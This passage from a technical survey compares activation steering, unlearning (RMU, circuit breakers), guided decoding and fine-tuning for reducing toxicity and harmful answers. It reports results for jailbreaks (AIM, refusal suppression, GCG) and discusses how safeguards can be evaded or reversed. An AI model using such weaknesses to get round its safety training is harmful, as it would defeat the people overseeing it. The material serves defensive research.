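The classifier learns from the average activation over each text, because nobody has labeled which tokens make a text toxic. The method can be added to CAA, ITI or other kinds of steering.

So far the direction has been the same for every prompt. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, argue that different jailbreaks call for different corrections, and write the general case as

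h′ = h + λ × g(h) × v(h)

Here λ is the overall strength, g determines whether to steer, and v sets the direction. The method groups the differences between preferred and undesired answers into clusters, takes the center of each cluster as a prototype vector, and blends the prototypes according to the prompt.

Flow-based steering learns v(h) as a path. A small network gives a velocity u(h, t) at every point, and the activation follows dh/dt = u(h, t) from t = 0 to t = 1, so how far it moves and in what direction depend on where it started. Weng and colleagues describe TruthFlow as a method that learns a separate vector for each query from the query's representation. A related family of methods uses optimal transport, which looks for the way to turn one set of points into another with the least total movement. According to Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, LinEAS rescales and shifts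 each coordinate so that undesired activations take on the distribution of desired ones.

In the two-dimensional example, a flow could move (3, 1) two units to the left and leave (1, 1) where it is. But a smooth flow moves neighboring points in similar ways, so the disguised prompt at (1.2, 1) would hardly move unless the training data led the network to move it differently. This matters in practice because some jailbreaks do resemble harmless prompts internally. Another layer or coordinate might separate them. If no activation available to the gate separates them, refining the gate won't help.

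### From activations to logits

At the last layer, the effect of steering is easy to calculate. If U is the matrix that converts the final vector h into logits, then

U(h + v) = Uh + Uv

The term Uv is the same for every prompt. Adding a vector here amounts to adding a fixed number to each token's logit, which multiplies the token's odds against any other token by a fixed factor. (Most models rescale the final vector just before applying U. The equation holds exactly if v goes in after that step.)

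To continue the example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, an insult and a polite word, whose logits are the first and second coordinates. Subtracting (2, 0) cuts the odds of the insult by a factor of e², about 7.4, in every context. Its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50 after the harmful prompt and from 0.50 to 0.12 after the harmless one. A fixed change like this can make a word rarer, but it can't distinguish a threat to kill someone from a question about how to kill a computer process. DExperts, the guided decoding method with an expert and an anti-expert, can do better because it recalculates its logit changes at each step from the text so far.

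A vector added at an earlier layer passes through more attention components and small networks before it reaches the logits. Suppose a later network has a unit that outputs the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds 2, and zero otherwise. Steering lowers this coordinate from 3 to 1 on the harmful prompt, which changes the unit's output from 1 to 0. On the harmless prompt, it lowers the coordinate from 1 to −1, and the output stays at 0. Steering in the middle layers can therefore affect the logits differently depending on the prompt, even without a gate, but its side effects are much harder to predict than a fixed list of logit changes.

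### Writing steering into the weights

Many of a model's components end in a linear step, Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights, x is the input and b is a constant vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector to the result gives

Wx + b + mv = Wx + (b + mv)

so anyone can get the same effect by changing the bias once and saving the model. Li and colleagues did this with ITI and released an edited Llama 2 7B that needs no steering software. Projection can also be permanent. Multiplying a matrix W by (I − rrᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, removes the component along r from everything W produces. Repeating this for each matrix and bias that writes to the activations keeps the whole model off that direction.

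Editing a bias cannot reproduce every form of steering. CAA adds its vector only after the user's prompt, but an edited bias applies at every position, including the prompt. A single bias also cannot reproduce a gate, because a gate's output changes with the activation.

A bias edit stays in the model when someone downloads the weights. But it doesn't change the original weight matrices, so any facts stored in them remain, and a user who knows the added vector can subtract it.

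Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this link to put steering and fine-tuning in a single formula. For any linear step, the treated model computes

(W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only b, while fine-tuning can change both W and b. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, restricts ΔW to the product of two thin matrices. Unlike a change to b, the term ΔW x varies with the input. In the example, fine-tuning can shift the first coordinate, x₁, by 1 − x₁, which is −2 for the harmful prompt and 0 for the harmless one. This is the projection with the harmless average restored, and it has the drawback described earlier. Fine-tuning can learn something like a gate by combining several such changes with the nonlinear parts of the network.

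Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of matched answers, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. They define "preference" as the log of the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. They derive "utility" from the pair's total probability, reasoning that a model producing incoherent text would assign little probability to either answer. Steering vectors, LoRA and local weight updates all produced similar curves. Preference rose roughly linearly at low strength and then leveled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides.

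Xu and colleagues explain this by assuming that normal activations lie near a curved surface. A small push changes the concept but keeps the activations near the surface, while a large one moves them to where later layers can't produce sensible text. Their formulas fit most of the curves with R² above 0.95, but the formula for preference has nine adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. They acknowledge that they mostly tested attributes such as sentiment and style, and left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

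One of their results suggests that how a steering vector is found can matter more than whether the model is changed with a vector or a weight update. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, the unmodified Gemma model scored 50%, which is chance, and steering with a difference-of-means vector raised the score only to 53%. Trained vectors scored 97% to 99%, while LoRA and local weight updates scored 99% to 100%. Comparisons that test steering only with difference-of-means vectors may therefore underrate it.

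### Strength, safety and general ability

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, ask how quickly the benefits and costs of steering grow. The first author also led the work on jailbreak prompts and mixture components in the previous section. Let B be the probability of a well-behaved answer minus the probability of a badly behaved one, B₀ its value without steering, and r the steering strength. Their first theorem gives a lower limit on good behavior:

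B ≥ tanh(k r + arctanh(B₀))

Here k combines how well the steering separates good answers from bad ones with how strongly the final layer responds. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line around zero and levels off at 1. Their second theorem gives an upper limit on the probability P of answering an unrelated question correctly, with P₀ as the value before steering:

P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × a × (1 + q²r²/2)]

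The number q measures how much noise the steering adds to the logits, and a, at most 1, measures how tight the limit is. As an illustration, take k = 0.5, q = 0.5 and a = 1, for a model that behaves badly 75% of the time and answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly:

| Strength r | Bad behavior, at most | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 90% |
| 1 | 52% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 83% |
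| 5 | 2% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 40% |

At low steering strength r, the reduction in bad behavior grows in proportion to r and the loss of accuracy in proportion to r², so doubling a low r doubles the reduction and quadruples a small loss. Beyond a strength of about 5 in this illustration, little bad behavior is left to remove and accuracy falls quickly.

The square comes from how random noise in the logits affects probabilities. On an unrelated question, steering raises some wrong answers' logits and lowers others. The exponential in softmax magnifies increases more than it shrinks decreases, so the wrong answers gain probability on average. For noise with standard deviation qr, the average gain is a factor of about 1 + q²r²/2.

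Wolf and colleagues assume that the change in the final layer grows in proportion to the steering strength, that this change separates good answers from bad ones by some minimum margin, and that its effect on the most likely answers is random for questions unrelated to the behavior. They checked these assumptions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. The first held at low strengths, and the noise on unrelated questions looked close to a normal distribution. The curves had the predicted shapes, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's typical behavior with moderate side effects. The constants matched less well, since k was about 0.1 to 0.3 when measured directly, but fitting the behavior curves required 0.5 to 3.

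Wolf and colleagues conclude that strong enough steering guarantees good behavior against any adversarial prompt. This depends almost entirely on their second assumption, that steering also pushes toward good answers on the attacker's prompt, and an attacker will look for prompts where it doesn't. Their third assumption, that steering affects other questions at random, is doubtful for subjects close to the unwanted behavior, such as virology when a model is steered away from biological weapons.

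The theorem also differs from Xu and colleagues' experiments at high steering strength. In the theorem, behavior keeps improving toward 1, while in Xu and colleagues' model the preference itself can weaken once the activations leave their normal range. Wolf and colleagues' first assumption holds only for fairly small pushes, so the lower rows of the table are best read as a rough indication of how the damage grows. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may damage general ability less, because it makes many small changes across several behaviors, whereas steering takes one large step in a single direction. They leave a proper analysis of fine-tuning for later work.

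### Training the weights to redirect activations

Ordinary fine-tuning judges a model by the text it produces. Representation-level training sets a target for the activations and adjusts the weights until the model reaches it. The unlearning method behind the WMDP results in the first section, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works this way. In the notation of *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), slightly simplified, its loss is

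L = average over hazardous text of ‖M(t) − c u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

M(t) is the trained model's activation at token t in a chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and c is a large number. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text toward one meaningless point, cu, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target cu is (6, 8). If the activation on a hazardous text starts at (3, 1), its loss is 3² + 7² = 58, and training reduces the loss by moving the activation toward the target.

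RMU's effect resembles a gated steering vector built into the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective* reports that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords and that, once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, it distorts the activations for all later tokens. The model's later layers then receive input unlike any in their training and tend to produce nonsense.

The best value of c depends on how large the original activations are. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant called Adaptive RMU that therefore scales the target to the length of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that pushing activations in a random direction doesn't account for which features hazardous and ordinary knowledge share. The steep drop in ordinary virology scores after RMU training is consistent with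 this criticism.

Li and colleagues, who introduced the method alongside the WMDP benchmark, argue that unlearning is safer than refusal training because a jailbroken model would still lack the dangerous knowledge. This assumes that training removes the knowledge, but the loss only requires the activations in one layer to move to a given target when the model processes hazardous text. A model can meet that requirement by blocking access to facts that remain in its weights.

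Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, make the connection with steering explicit by replacing the random vector with a concept vector w of length 1. They train activations on hazardous text toward one of two targets:

addition: M₀(t) + c w  
projection: M₀(t) − c (M₀(t) · w) w

Addition and projection are the two basic steering operations, used here as training goals. On Zephyr-7B, training with addition lowered the WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6% with a random vector and to 28.2% with a truthfulness vector. Projection with a random vector lowered it only to 50.2%. Dang and colleagues explain that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept, so projecting it out removes very little of the concept. Adding the truthfulness vector also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness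 from 39.0% to 44.9%, while adding the random vector left it about the same. The choice of vector therefore affects behavior unrelated to the hazardous text, which an unlearning score alone doesn't measure.

Circuit breakers adapt the idea to harmful answers in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that RMU's fixed target required a lot of tuning. Their main version, representation rerouting, asks only that the new activation be perpendicular to the old one:

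rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of M(t) and M₀(t)), on harmful text  
retain loss = ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖, on ordinary text

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Because the loss is the maximum of this similarity and 0, turning a vector past a right angle doesn't reduce it further. Moving the harmful example from (3, 1) to the harmless average (1, 1) would give a loss of 0.89, but moving it to (−1, 3) would give a loss of 0. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts until the two losses count equally.

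The training data determine what the circuit breaker responds to. A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations that accompany a harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues train on harmful answers with the requests removed. For ordinary text they use general conversations and XSTest, and for Llama 3 they add examples of correct refusals. Because these models are trained on XSTest, a good XSTest score would be weak evidence that they avoid over-refusal.

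Zou and colleagues call the method attack-agnostic, reasoning that a harmful answer depends on the same internal states whichever prompt produced it. If so, a defender needs to cover every kind of harmful answer rather than every jailbreak. But the training covers only answers like those in its data, and a new attack might produce a harmful answer in another language or style through different activations.

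They also describe circuit breaking as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output. The rerouting loss doesn't establish that either. Rotating every harmful activation by a quarter turn, for example from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), brings the loss to zero but destroys no information, because rotating the vectors back restores them exactly. Real training may not produce such a simple rotation, but we can't tell from a low loss whether the model would learn to reverse the change in a short run of further fine-tuning.

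## Toxicity benchmarks: less toxic text and what it costs in fluency

Toxicity benchmarks measure the trade-off between strong interventions and readable text. Few studies test guided decoding, steering and fine-tuning on the same model, and the ranking of the methods varies a lot between studies.

### The 2021 DExperts experiment

In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared their method, DExperts, with methods of all three kinds. They took 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and, for each, sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They measured toxicity with Perspective API and perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

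| Method | Kind | Chance of a toxic text among 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | Hybrid: a classifier edits activations | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Further training on clean text | Fine-tuning | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | Guided decoding | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts (large) | Guided decoding | 0.128 | 32.41 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most and raised perplexity only about as much as further training did. GeDi also reduced toxicity considerably but more than doubled perplexity. When Liu and colleagues generated text from the non-toxic expert alone, toxicity was 0.464, so most of the benefit must come from subtracting the toxic model. Subtracting the toxic model without using the non-toxic expert lowered toxicity to 0.191, but perplexity rose to 52.02 and the continuations became less varied.

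The other two families had weak representatives in this test. The further training used the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about 150,000 documents, and never showed the model toxic text as an example of what to avoid. DPO did not exist yet. PPLM, which was run on only 1,000 prompts because it is slow, made almost no difference, although it worked in other tests. Gehman and colleagues used it to cut the same measure from 0.48 to 0.17 on a smaller GPT-2, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues cut it from 0.44 to 0.25 on a model with 1.4 billion parameters (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier for their larger model, and the settings may not have carried over.

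The figure of 0.128 is the chance of at least one toxic text among 25. If every continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic, then

p = 1 − (1 − 0.128)^(1/25) ≈ 0.55%

compared with 2.9% for the untreated model. This is close to the lowest rate that fits the data. If toxic continuations cluster on a few difficult prompts, as they probably do, many of the failing prompts produced more than one, and the average rate is higher. Even at 0.55%, a service that wrote a million such continuations a day would produce more than 5,000 toxic ones.

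Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations for 120 of the prompts. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 about 10% more often than the reverse. That difference is modest compared with the automatic scores, but most GPT-2 continuations are harmless. The raters found the two models equally fluent, although DExperts had raised perplexity by about a quarter.

DExperts appealed to people with little computing power because three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments, using one graphics processor, was enough to bring toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. It also worked on a small version of GPT-3, whose weights Liu and colleagues could not access, lowering the chance of a toxic text from 0.515 to 0.111.

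### Toxic pretraining data and the OLMo-1B experiments

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with fine-tuning but did not test guided decoding. The researchers also varied the amount of toxic text in the model's original training data, which most studies do not vary. They steered with ITI, a method that Kenneth Li, the first author, had helped develop.

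Li and colleagues base their hypothesis on the fact that when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some directions have to overlap, so steering along one also disturbs others. They trained toy transformers with four dimensions and twelve features. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and adding examples reduced the overlap. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore have a poorly separated toxicity direction, which would make steering less precise.

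To test this on a real language model, the researchers trained versions of the small open model OLMo-1B from scratch. All versions were trained on the same amount of filtered web text, plus posts from the forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations slightly more accurately in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but classifiers reached high accuracy on more attention heads, and ITI uses only the heads where accuracy is highest.

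Li and colleagues then tried a prompt asking for respectful output, ITI on 30 heads at three strengths, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and DPO. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 3,000 prompts from each of ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). They reported loss on ordinary web text. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so a loss of 2.60 is a perplexity of 13.5.

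| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | RTP, clean data | Perplexity, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% toxic data | RTP, 10% toxic data | Perplexity, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
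| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 14.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 15.0 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 15.3 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 10% toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, but after each treatment it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Above 10%, toxicity under steering began to rise again.

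Steering had an advantage over fine-tuning in this test because it targeted toxicity specifically, while neither fine-tuning dataset was about toxicity. The supervised training used general instruction data, including code, and DPO used a general collection of preferred and rejected answers. The probes that Li and colleagues describe were also trained on ToxiGen, one of the two test sets, so the RealToxicityPrompts scores are probably the fairer comparison.

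DPO does surprisingly well on those scores when 10% of the pretraining data is toxic. Toxicity fell from 46.1 to 13.0, slightly lower than with medium steering, and perplexity was 15.3, compared with 17.3 for medium steering. With clean pretraining data, DPO barely reduced toxicity, from 31.2 to 29.7. The preference data was the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the different pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning gained much less. DPO might have done better still with pairs chosen to contrast toxic with polite answers, but the study did not include such a run.

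These perplexities measure how well the model predicts text written by people, not how well another model predicts the text it generates. Strong steering gave the 10% model a toxicity score of 2.6 but nearly doubled its perplexity. MMLU is a poor measure of lost general ability here, because the untreated models scored only 31% to 33% and guessing gives 25%.

Li and colleagues also ran a white-box attack, meaning one with full access to the model. The method, GCG, searches for a string of text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They used 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection:

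| Pretraining data | Attack success rate, no steering | Attack success rate, strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% toxic | 82% | 38.5% |

Steering roughly halved the attack's success rate, a much larger drop than chance would explain. The smaller gap between the two steered models is less certain, since it is only 15 requests out of 200. The success rates against both steered models are still high for a defense, and some attacks may have failed only because strong steering damaged the text. Li and colleagues didn't attack the models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, so we can't tell from this experiment whether steering resists the attack better than training does.

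### One target, reached by decoding and by training

The mathematics earlier showed that a perfect guide and a perfectly trained model would produce the same distribution of answers. *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this by comparing NADO, a guided decoding method similar to FUDGE, with a training method that uses the same kind of guide.

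Attribute-controlled fine-tuning penalizes the main model for departing from the next-token probabilities that NADO's guide would give. As the main model changes, Meng and colleagues update the guide and repeat the process. In a first test on Llama-7B, the share of toxic texts on ToxiGen prompts fell from 23.0% to 14.4% with NADO, 12.3% with reinforcement learning and 10.9% with the new method. Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement over NADO to the repeated updates, since the guide's estimates become more accurate as the model gets closer to the target.

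A second test also measured general ability, using MMLU and a set of commonsense reasoning questions. This time the training data combined toxicity prompts with Wikipedia text. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama-7B: toxic | Llama-7B: MMLU | Llama-7B: commonsense | Falcon-7B: toxic | Falcon-7B: MMLU | Falcon-7B: commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 76.1 |
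| Training on filtered text | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8 | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| NADO decoding | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 72.5 |
| Attribute-controlled fine-tuning | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 74.5 |

On Falcon-7B the decoder and the trained model were equally toxic, as the theory would suggest, but the decoder lost more general ability. The training method in the last row includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior on Wikipedia text, and this penalty, rather than the change to the weights, seems to preserve ability. Without it, Llama-7B's commonsense score fell to 71.9% and its MMLU score to 30.4%, about the same as with NADO. A decoder that intervened only on risky text, as CARE does, might preserve much of the same ability.

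Meng and colleagues left out activation steering and DPO, arguing that a toxicity score is a better training signal than pairs of answers when one is available. The ToxiGen classifier provided the training signal and also graded the results, which may make the methods trained on it look better than they are.

They also trained Llama-7B on comments labeled for toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at recognizing toxic comments but raised its own average toxicity score from 0.315 to 0.344. With the penalty for toxic output, the score fell to 0.288, and recognition improved almost as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. The OLMo-1B models with toxic pretraining data followed the same pattern, which fits the view that these methods change how often a model is toxic without removing what it has learned.

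### Newer models and reversed rankings

*From Chaos to Cure* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also compares methods of all three kinds, this time on GPT-2 XL. It uses 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with the same 20-token limit and 25 samples. DExperts reduced the chance of a toxic text from 0.584 to 0.257. Further training on clean text reduced it to 0.254, with a perplexity of 40.3 compared with 59.1 for DExperts. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same training method had left almost three times as many prompts with a toxic continuation as DExperts did. UniDetox, a newer fine-tuning method that trains on a specially constructed dataset, reached 0.212 without raising perplexity.

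Shang and colleagues tested fewer methods, without fine-tuning, on three models with about 7 billion parameters. Each cell below gives the chance that at least one of 25 texts is toxic, followed by perplexity. DeStein is a steering method that adds a direction to selected attention heads. Their own method, MAAD, uses a 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite the toxic parts of the prompt and correct the main model's response, so it is closer to guided decoding than to steering or fine-tuning.

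| Model | None | DExperts | DeStein | MAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.584 / 32.6 | 0.257 / 59.1 | 0.127 / 43.3 | 0.071 / 26.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.594 / 33.8 | 0.261 / 55.7 | 0.118 / 49.9 | 0.059 / 25.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.688 / 31.2 | 0.294 / 54.5 | 0.135 / 39.0 | 0.069 / 23.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.621 / 43.8 | 0.276 / 72.5 | 0.107 / 56.3 | 0.064 / 25.9 |

On all four models, steering with DeStein produced less toxic text than DExperts, at lower perplexity. Steering does not beat every guided decoding method, however. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compared methods of both kinds on GPT-2 Large, using 1,199 especially difficult prompts. DeStein left 6.2% of prompts with a toxic continuation, at a perplexity of 8.72. RAD, a guided decoding method that scores candidate tokens with a reward model, left 4.6%, at a perplexity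 of 7.21. DExperts lowered the share only from 63.9% to 56.2%.

DExperts thus cut the share of prompts with toxic continuations by 75% in its developers' test, 56% in Shang and colleagues' and 12% in Saglam and Kalogerias'. The prompts got harder, but temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, probably matters too. Saglam and Kalogerias mostly used 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so a small change to the logits has no effect unless it puts a different token first. They give a similar explanation for the failure of SASA, Ko and colleagues' method, which builds a discriminator from the model's own activations. At the highest strength used in each test, SASA on GPT-2 Large lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 63.9% to 62.1% at temperature 0.1 with three samples, but from 99.1% to 44.3% at temperature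 1.0 with 25 samples.

Saglam and Kalogerias' own method, TIDE, alters the vectors into which the model first converts the prompt's tokens. It generates a continuation, gets a toxicity score for it from Perspective API, tries small random changes to the vectors, and adjusts them in whichever direction lowers the score. It stops once the score is below 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 61.7% to 6.0%, while perplexity rose from 3.54 to 5.21. RAD reduced the share to 9.8% at almost the same perplexity and took about one second per prompt, compared with nine for TIDE.

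TIDE uses the same scorer that later grades its output, which inflates its results. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore graded the texts again with Detoxify, an open classifier. On GPT-2 Large, at similar perplexity, the average score of the most toxic continuation was originally 0.156 for TIDE and 0.209 for RAD. With Detoxify, the scores were 0.114 and 0.121, so most of TIDE's lead disappeared. On Qwen3-4B, however, TIDE kept a large lead.

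This study does not test fine-tuning, and it tests steering methods only on GPT-2 because Saglam and Kalogerias judged the available implementations too specific to that model. The newer comparisons therefore don't show whether steering or targeted DPO works better on a larger model. They also use base models, which continue a text and lack the safety training that chat models receive. The largest has 8 billion parameters.

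### What the toxicity scores measure

Most of these results depend on Perspective API, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that it was never suited to this use. They reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. One of their criticisms is that researchers used Perspective circularly, both to choose training data and to grade the resulting models, which rewards a model for sharing the classifier's mistakes.

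They name DExperts as an example. Its expert and anti-expert actually learned from comments labeled by people, but the comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so DExperts and Perspective probably reflect similar definitions of toxicity. The further training in Liu and colleagues' table has a more direct problem, because the clean documents were chosen using Perspective itself. Detoxify isn't fully independent either, because its training data also come from Jigsaw's competitions, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. This weakens the check on TIDE.

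High Perspective scores also become less reliable as the methods improve, because toxic text becomes rarer. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 that many researchers read as the probability that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose nine in ten texts that score 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic. If only 10% of a model's texts are toxic, Bayes' rule implies that 50% of those scoring 0.9 are toxic. If only 1% of the model's texts are toxic, the share falls to about 8%.

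This may partly explain why people who checked the scores for Welbl and colleagues increasingly disagreed with the high ones that remained after strong treatment. The study combined several methods, including training on filtered data, PPLM and a simple filter that draws up to four samples and returns the first one that a separate classifier accepts. On non-toxic prompts, the filter alone cut the chance of a toxic text from 0.44 to 0.05, and combinations reached 0.01. Average human ratings fell along with the automatic ones, so the improvement was real, but a further drop from 0.02 to 0.01 may mean very little. The raters also disagreed with one another, and their agreement on the untreated model's text was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

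Scoring short continuations produces both false positives and false negatives. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens often give too little context for a judgment, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like an insult. People and the classifier agreed more on longer texts, but longer texts also give a model more chances to produce something toxic. If DExperts' rate of 0.55% applied to every stretch of 20 tokens, about one in ten answers of 400 tokens would contain something toxic. Perspective would not reliably catch it, because the service read only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation omitted.

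Results from different years are hard to compare because Jigsaw has retrained its scoring service without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. To keep some comparison possible after the service closes, they have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

### What perplexity says about fluency

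Perplexity is also hard to compare across studies. Untreated GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 25.45 in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 4.13 in Saglam and Kalogerias's. The two studies used different prompts and temperatures, and a lower temperature makes text more predictable.

The choice of scoring model can reverse a ranking. Saglam and Kalogerias scored each model's text with a larger model from the same family, and measured a perplexity of 3.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.28 for Qwen3-4B. When they scored both with Qwen3-14B, Llama's perplexity rose to 4.46 and Qwen's fell to 4.09. Models from one family share training data and a tokenizer, so they assign lower perplexity to each other's text.

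MAAD's text had a lower perplexity than that of the untreated models, which would mean that detoxification improved their fluency. We should be suspicious of this result, because the small model that rewrites the text and the model that scored it are both Llama models. MAAD also discards every token less than a tenth as likely as the top candidate, which makes any text more predictable. Without this step, its perplexity on GPT-2 XL was 29.1, closer to the untreated model's 32.6 but still below it. Perplexity could also easily miss when a polite, grammatical continuation is off topic. Shang and colleagues measured relevance separately, by comparing the meaning of each prompt with that of its continuation. On GPT-2 XL, similarity fell from 0.506 to 0.418 with DExperts and 0.429 with DeStein, while MAAD raised it slightly.

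Average perplexity can also hide whether a method makes every sentence slightly awkward or badly damages a few outputs, which users would experience very differently. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to control whether text was positive or negative, they traced its high average perplexity to a few extreme failures, with most of the text unaffected.

### Text by and about minority groups

Averages also hide which groups are most affected by the loss in quality. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested fine-tuning on non-toxic data and decoding with a toxicity discriminator. Both reduced toxicity, but they also made the models disproportionately worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority identities. The quality of continuations dropped when prompts were in African American English.

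The likely cause is that the names of minority groups and features of this dialect appear unusually often in training comments labeled toxic, so a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A decoder that uses such a classifier makes these words less likely even in a friendly sentence, and a model trained on the classifier's scores learns to do the same.

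Welbl and colleagues found the same harm with a wider set of methods and texts. Detoxification made their models worse at predicting texts about marginalized groups, even when those texts were positive, and texts in those groups' dialects. They also warn that detoxification can worsen these biases even when the model scores well on standard measures of text quality.

Later work has found more examples of this problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged too much LGBTQ content and too many reclaimed slurs, yet missed hatred aimed at minorities in less obvious language. A model tuned to score well on Perspective could therefore avoid mentioning a group and still insult it subtly. Perspective also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but its English equivalent at 0.97. A method that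 relied on these scores would suppress harmless German text and let Hindi abuse through.

Researchers have examined steering less closely on this point, although a direction computed from the same labeled comments could encode the same associations. The 2026 comparisons by Shang and colleagues and by Saglam and Kalogerias report perplexity averaged over all prompts, so a method could score well while producing noticeably worse text for speakers of one dialect.

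## Refusal benchmarks: jailbreak resistance, over-refusal and loss of ability

A model can have a low toxicity score and still help with a dangerous request, because it can give the help in polite language. Refusal benchmarks directly measure whether a model refuses such requests. In a study that used the same safety data for both methods, DPO did much better than steering on these benchmarks.

### DPO and steering on the same pairs of answers

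Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, three chat models that already refuse many harmful requests. They took 5,406 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers with safety labels. They used DPO to train the models to prefer the safe answers. CAA and a probe-based method modeled on ITI used the same pairs to find a fixed steering direction, while flow steering used them to learn a path from unsafe to safe activations.

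The test requests came from StrongREJECT, and each was wrapped in one of two well-known jailbreaks. AIM is a role-play prompt, and refusal suppression discourages the model from using refusal phrases. A judge model counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable help, and its verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of 624 answers. Over-refusal is the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. The figures are averages over the three models.

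| Method | AIM success | Refusal suppression success | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 | 0.288 | 0.205 | 0.659 | 0.788 | 0.747 |
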